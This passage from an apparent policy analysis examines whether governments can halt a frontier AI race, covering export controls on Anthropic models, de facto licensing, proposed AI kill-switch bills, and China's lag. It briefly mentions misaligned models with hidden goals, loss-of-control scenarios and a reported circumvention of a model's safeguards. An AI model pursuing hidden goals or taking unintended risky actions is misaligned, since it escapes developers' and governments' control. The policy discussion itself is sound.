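| Data-protection regulators in EU countries | Stop a service from processing personal data | Italy: ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025 |
| California | Fine a company that does not publish its safety plans or report serious incidents; no power to block | None known |
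| Chinese regulators | Require a security assessment before a chatbot opens to the public | Routine |

New York's law on frontier models, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's. A state attorney general could also use consumer law to ask a court to stop the sale of a harmful product, but no state has tried this against a frontier model. The European power depends on a model being on the European market, so it would largely not cover a model that a company used only in its own laboratories in California.

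The June order against Anthropic is the best evidence of how fast a government can act. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and restricted access to two models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Reuters reported that the official reason was fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries would use the models.

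David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as little more than asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. An official later told Congress that the letter had not needed review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). According to DW, the department lifted the controls after about two and a half weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively finding and fixing security problems.

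The episode shows that the government can stop a leading company's sales almost at once, but not that it can stop a race. OpenAI and Google could keep selling their models, so the order put Anthropic at a disadvantage. The order also applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept selling to Americans, and its American staff could have kept developing the next model.

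The legal basis is also doubtful. Rozenshtein explains that the rules clearly cover model weights, but that the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use a model over the internet. Officials have not traditionally treated this as an export, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that. Just Security argued that the President could not lawfully require companies to get permission before releasing models unless an existing law or a new one from Congress authorized it.

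Officially, the United States does not require a licence to release an AI model. The President's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly rules out using its testing programme to create a mandatory licence. In practice the position is less clear. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the government cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this licensing in all but name in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The official who testified to Congress gave that reading some support when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary route.

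This informal power is poorly suited to preventing a takeover. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the government chooses which models to cover based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The threshold is classified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), and the government had still not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A misaligned model that could break into networks would probably meet the threshold, but testers who look for hacking skill may not look for hidden goals. Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to know whether the government treats their competitors the same way, as a common rule requires.

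Members of Congress have proposed clearer government powers over AI models. A bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model has taken a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Another draft, which Senate negotiators discussed in September, would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither has become law. The shutdown bill addresses takeover most directly, but a shutdown order works only while people can still enforce it, whereas a power to stop training would apply earlier.

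### China as a reason not to stop

Companies have used China as an argument against regulation for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed it. In its 2025 comments on the government's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify proposals ranging from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules.

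Transformer also doubts that the Chinese government is racing towards AI that matches people at everything. China's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention this goal and focuses on spreading existing AI through industry. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

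This is good evidence against a Chinese state project, but Chinese companies are still competing. In early September Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot and Z.AI above Google. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AI of that kind, and they could catch up during an American pause even without help from their government. The argument about China could be right even if a company benefits from it, and companies that favour limits also use it. Amodei, who opposes a complete halt for this reason, has also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

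How much time an American stop could gain therefore depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. More recent evidence is less precise. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* noted that Moonshot and Z.AI released models with comparable hacking abilities within days of the June order, but acknowledged that this did not prove they had matched Mythos. The American lead may also be larger than public models suggest, because American companies keep their newest models internal for a month or more before release, though Chinese companies may do so too.

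Suppose the lag is seven months and Chinese companies keep up their present speed.

1. If American companies stop completely, Chinese models draw level after seven months.
2. If American companies slow to half speed, Chinese models draw level after 14 months. By then the American companies have made seven months of progress, so they are seven months later than they would have been.
3. At three-quarters speed, the Chinese companies need 28 months, and the total delay is again seven months.

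Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the delay over a longer period but doesn't add to it. Amodei has said that an extra year or two would be useful for safety research. If Chinese companies are seven months behind, American companies could get 29% to 58% of that time before losing the lead. If they are four months behind, the range is 17% to 33%. These figures could be higher, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. They could be lower if Chinese companies hired researchers who left the United States because of the stop.

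The American administration previously put rapid innovation ahead of safeguards to beat China, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 June, three days after the order on testing, Trump told the national security agencies to make the strongest models widely available to their staff. A government that wants these models for its own use has a reason to keep their developers working. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

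However, rivalry between states can also make a government restrict its companies. Officials stopped Fable and Mythos because they feared that China and Russia would use them. But *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, argued that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign markets. Fear of a rival state seems likely to make a government guard its strongest models more closely without making it slow their development.

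### Which race is easier to stop

Companies are arguably easier to stop than states because they are subject to law. A government can search their offices, fine them, prosecute their executives and cut off their supply of chips. It can also find them easily, since a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. Their own staff would help, as more than a thousand of them have signed a petition asking the government to buy time. Their managers might welcome a limit as well. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that one company cannot slow down without regulators. A company that pauses under a government order does not have to trust its competitors to pause too, whereas the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention had to trust the Soviet Union to comply.

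People who think companies are harder to stop argue that more people would have to agree. Two leaders who both want to stop can do so, and Kennedy's and Khrushchev's negotiators finished the test ban in less than two weeks once they had given up on banning underground tests. In a company race, thousands of investors each gain from the next model, and any who sell their shares sell them to someone who also wants that model built. About 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a stop would reduce many voters' savings. The companies can also spend money on politics. Transformer reported that a group funded by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates. If a government halted the present companies, their researchers could start another one or move abroad, and could begin from a Chinese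 model that anyone can download.

Much of the second argument is about getting a law passed. Investors and lobbyists can prevent an order, but the June episode suggests that they can do little in the first hours after one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around a trillion dollars and disagreed with the government's evidence, but it complied the same evening. New companies are a more lasting problem, though training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, most of them from one supplier, so a new company would have trouble doing it secretly. But nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

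A race between companies is easier to stop than a race between states if the government wants to stop all its companies, the law covers training and internal use as well as sales, and the stop ends before foreign competitors catch up. The American government currently has neither the will nor the legal power, though a serious accident could change both. If the stop has to last longer than that, the government must either let Chinese companies take the lead or reach an agreement with China. The race between companies then becomes as hard to stop as a race between states.

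If the two governments did agree, enforcing the agreement on companies would probably be the easier part. The Chinese government already decides which chatbots can open to the public, and in November 2020 it halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. Each government would still worry that the other was continuing in a secret laboratory of its own, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after signing the 1972 ban, and company law offers no protection against that. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes tracking AI chips, starting with manufacturers and distributors, so that inspectors can find them and check them or shut them down. A tracking system would take time to set up and would have to account for the chips that both countries already own.
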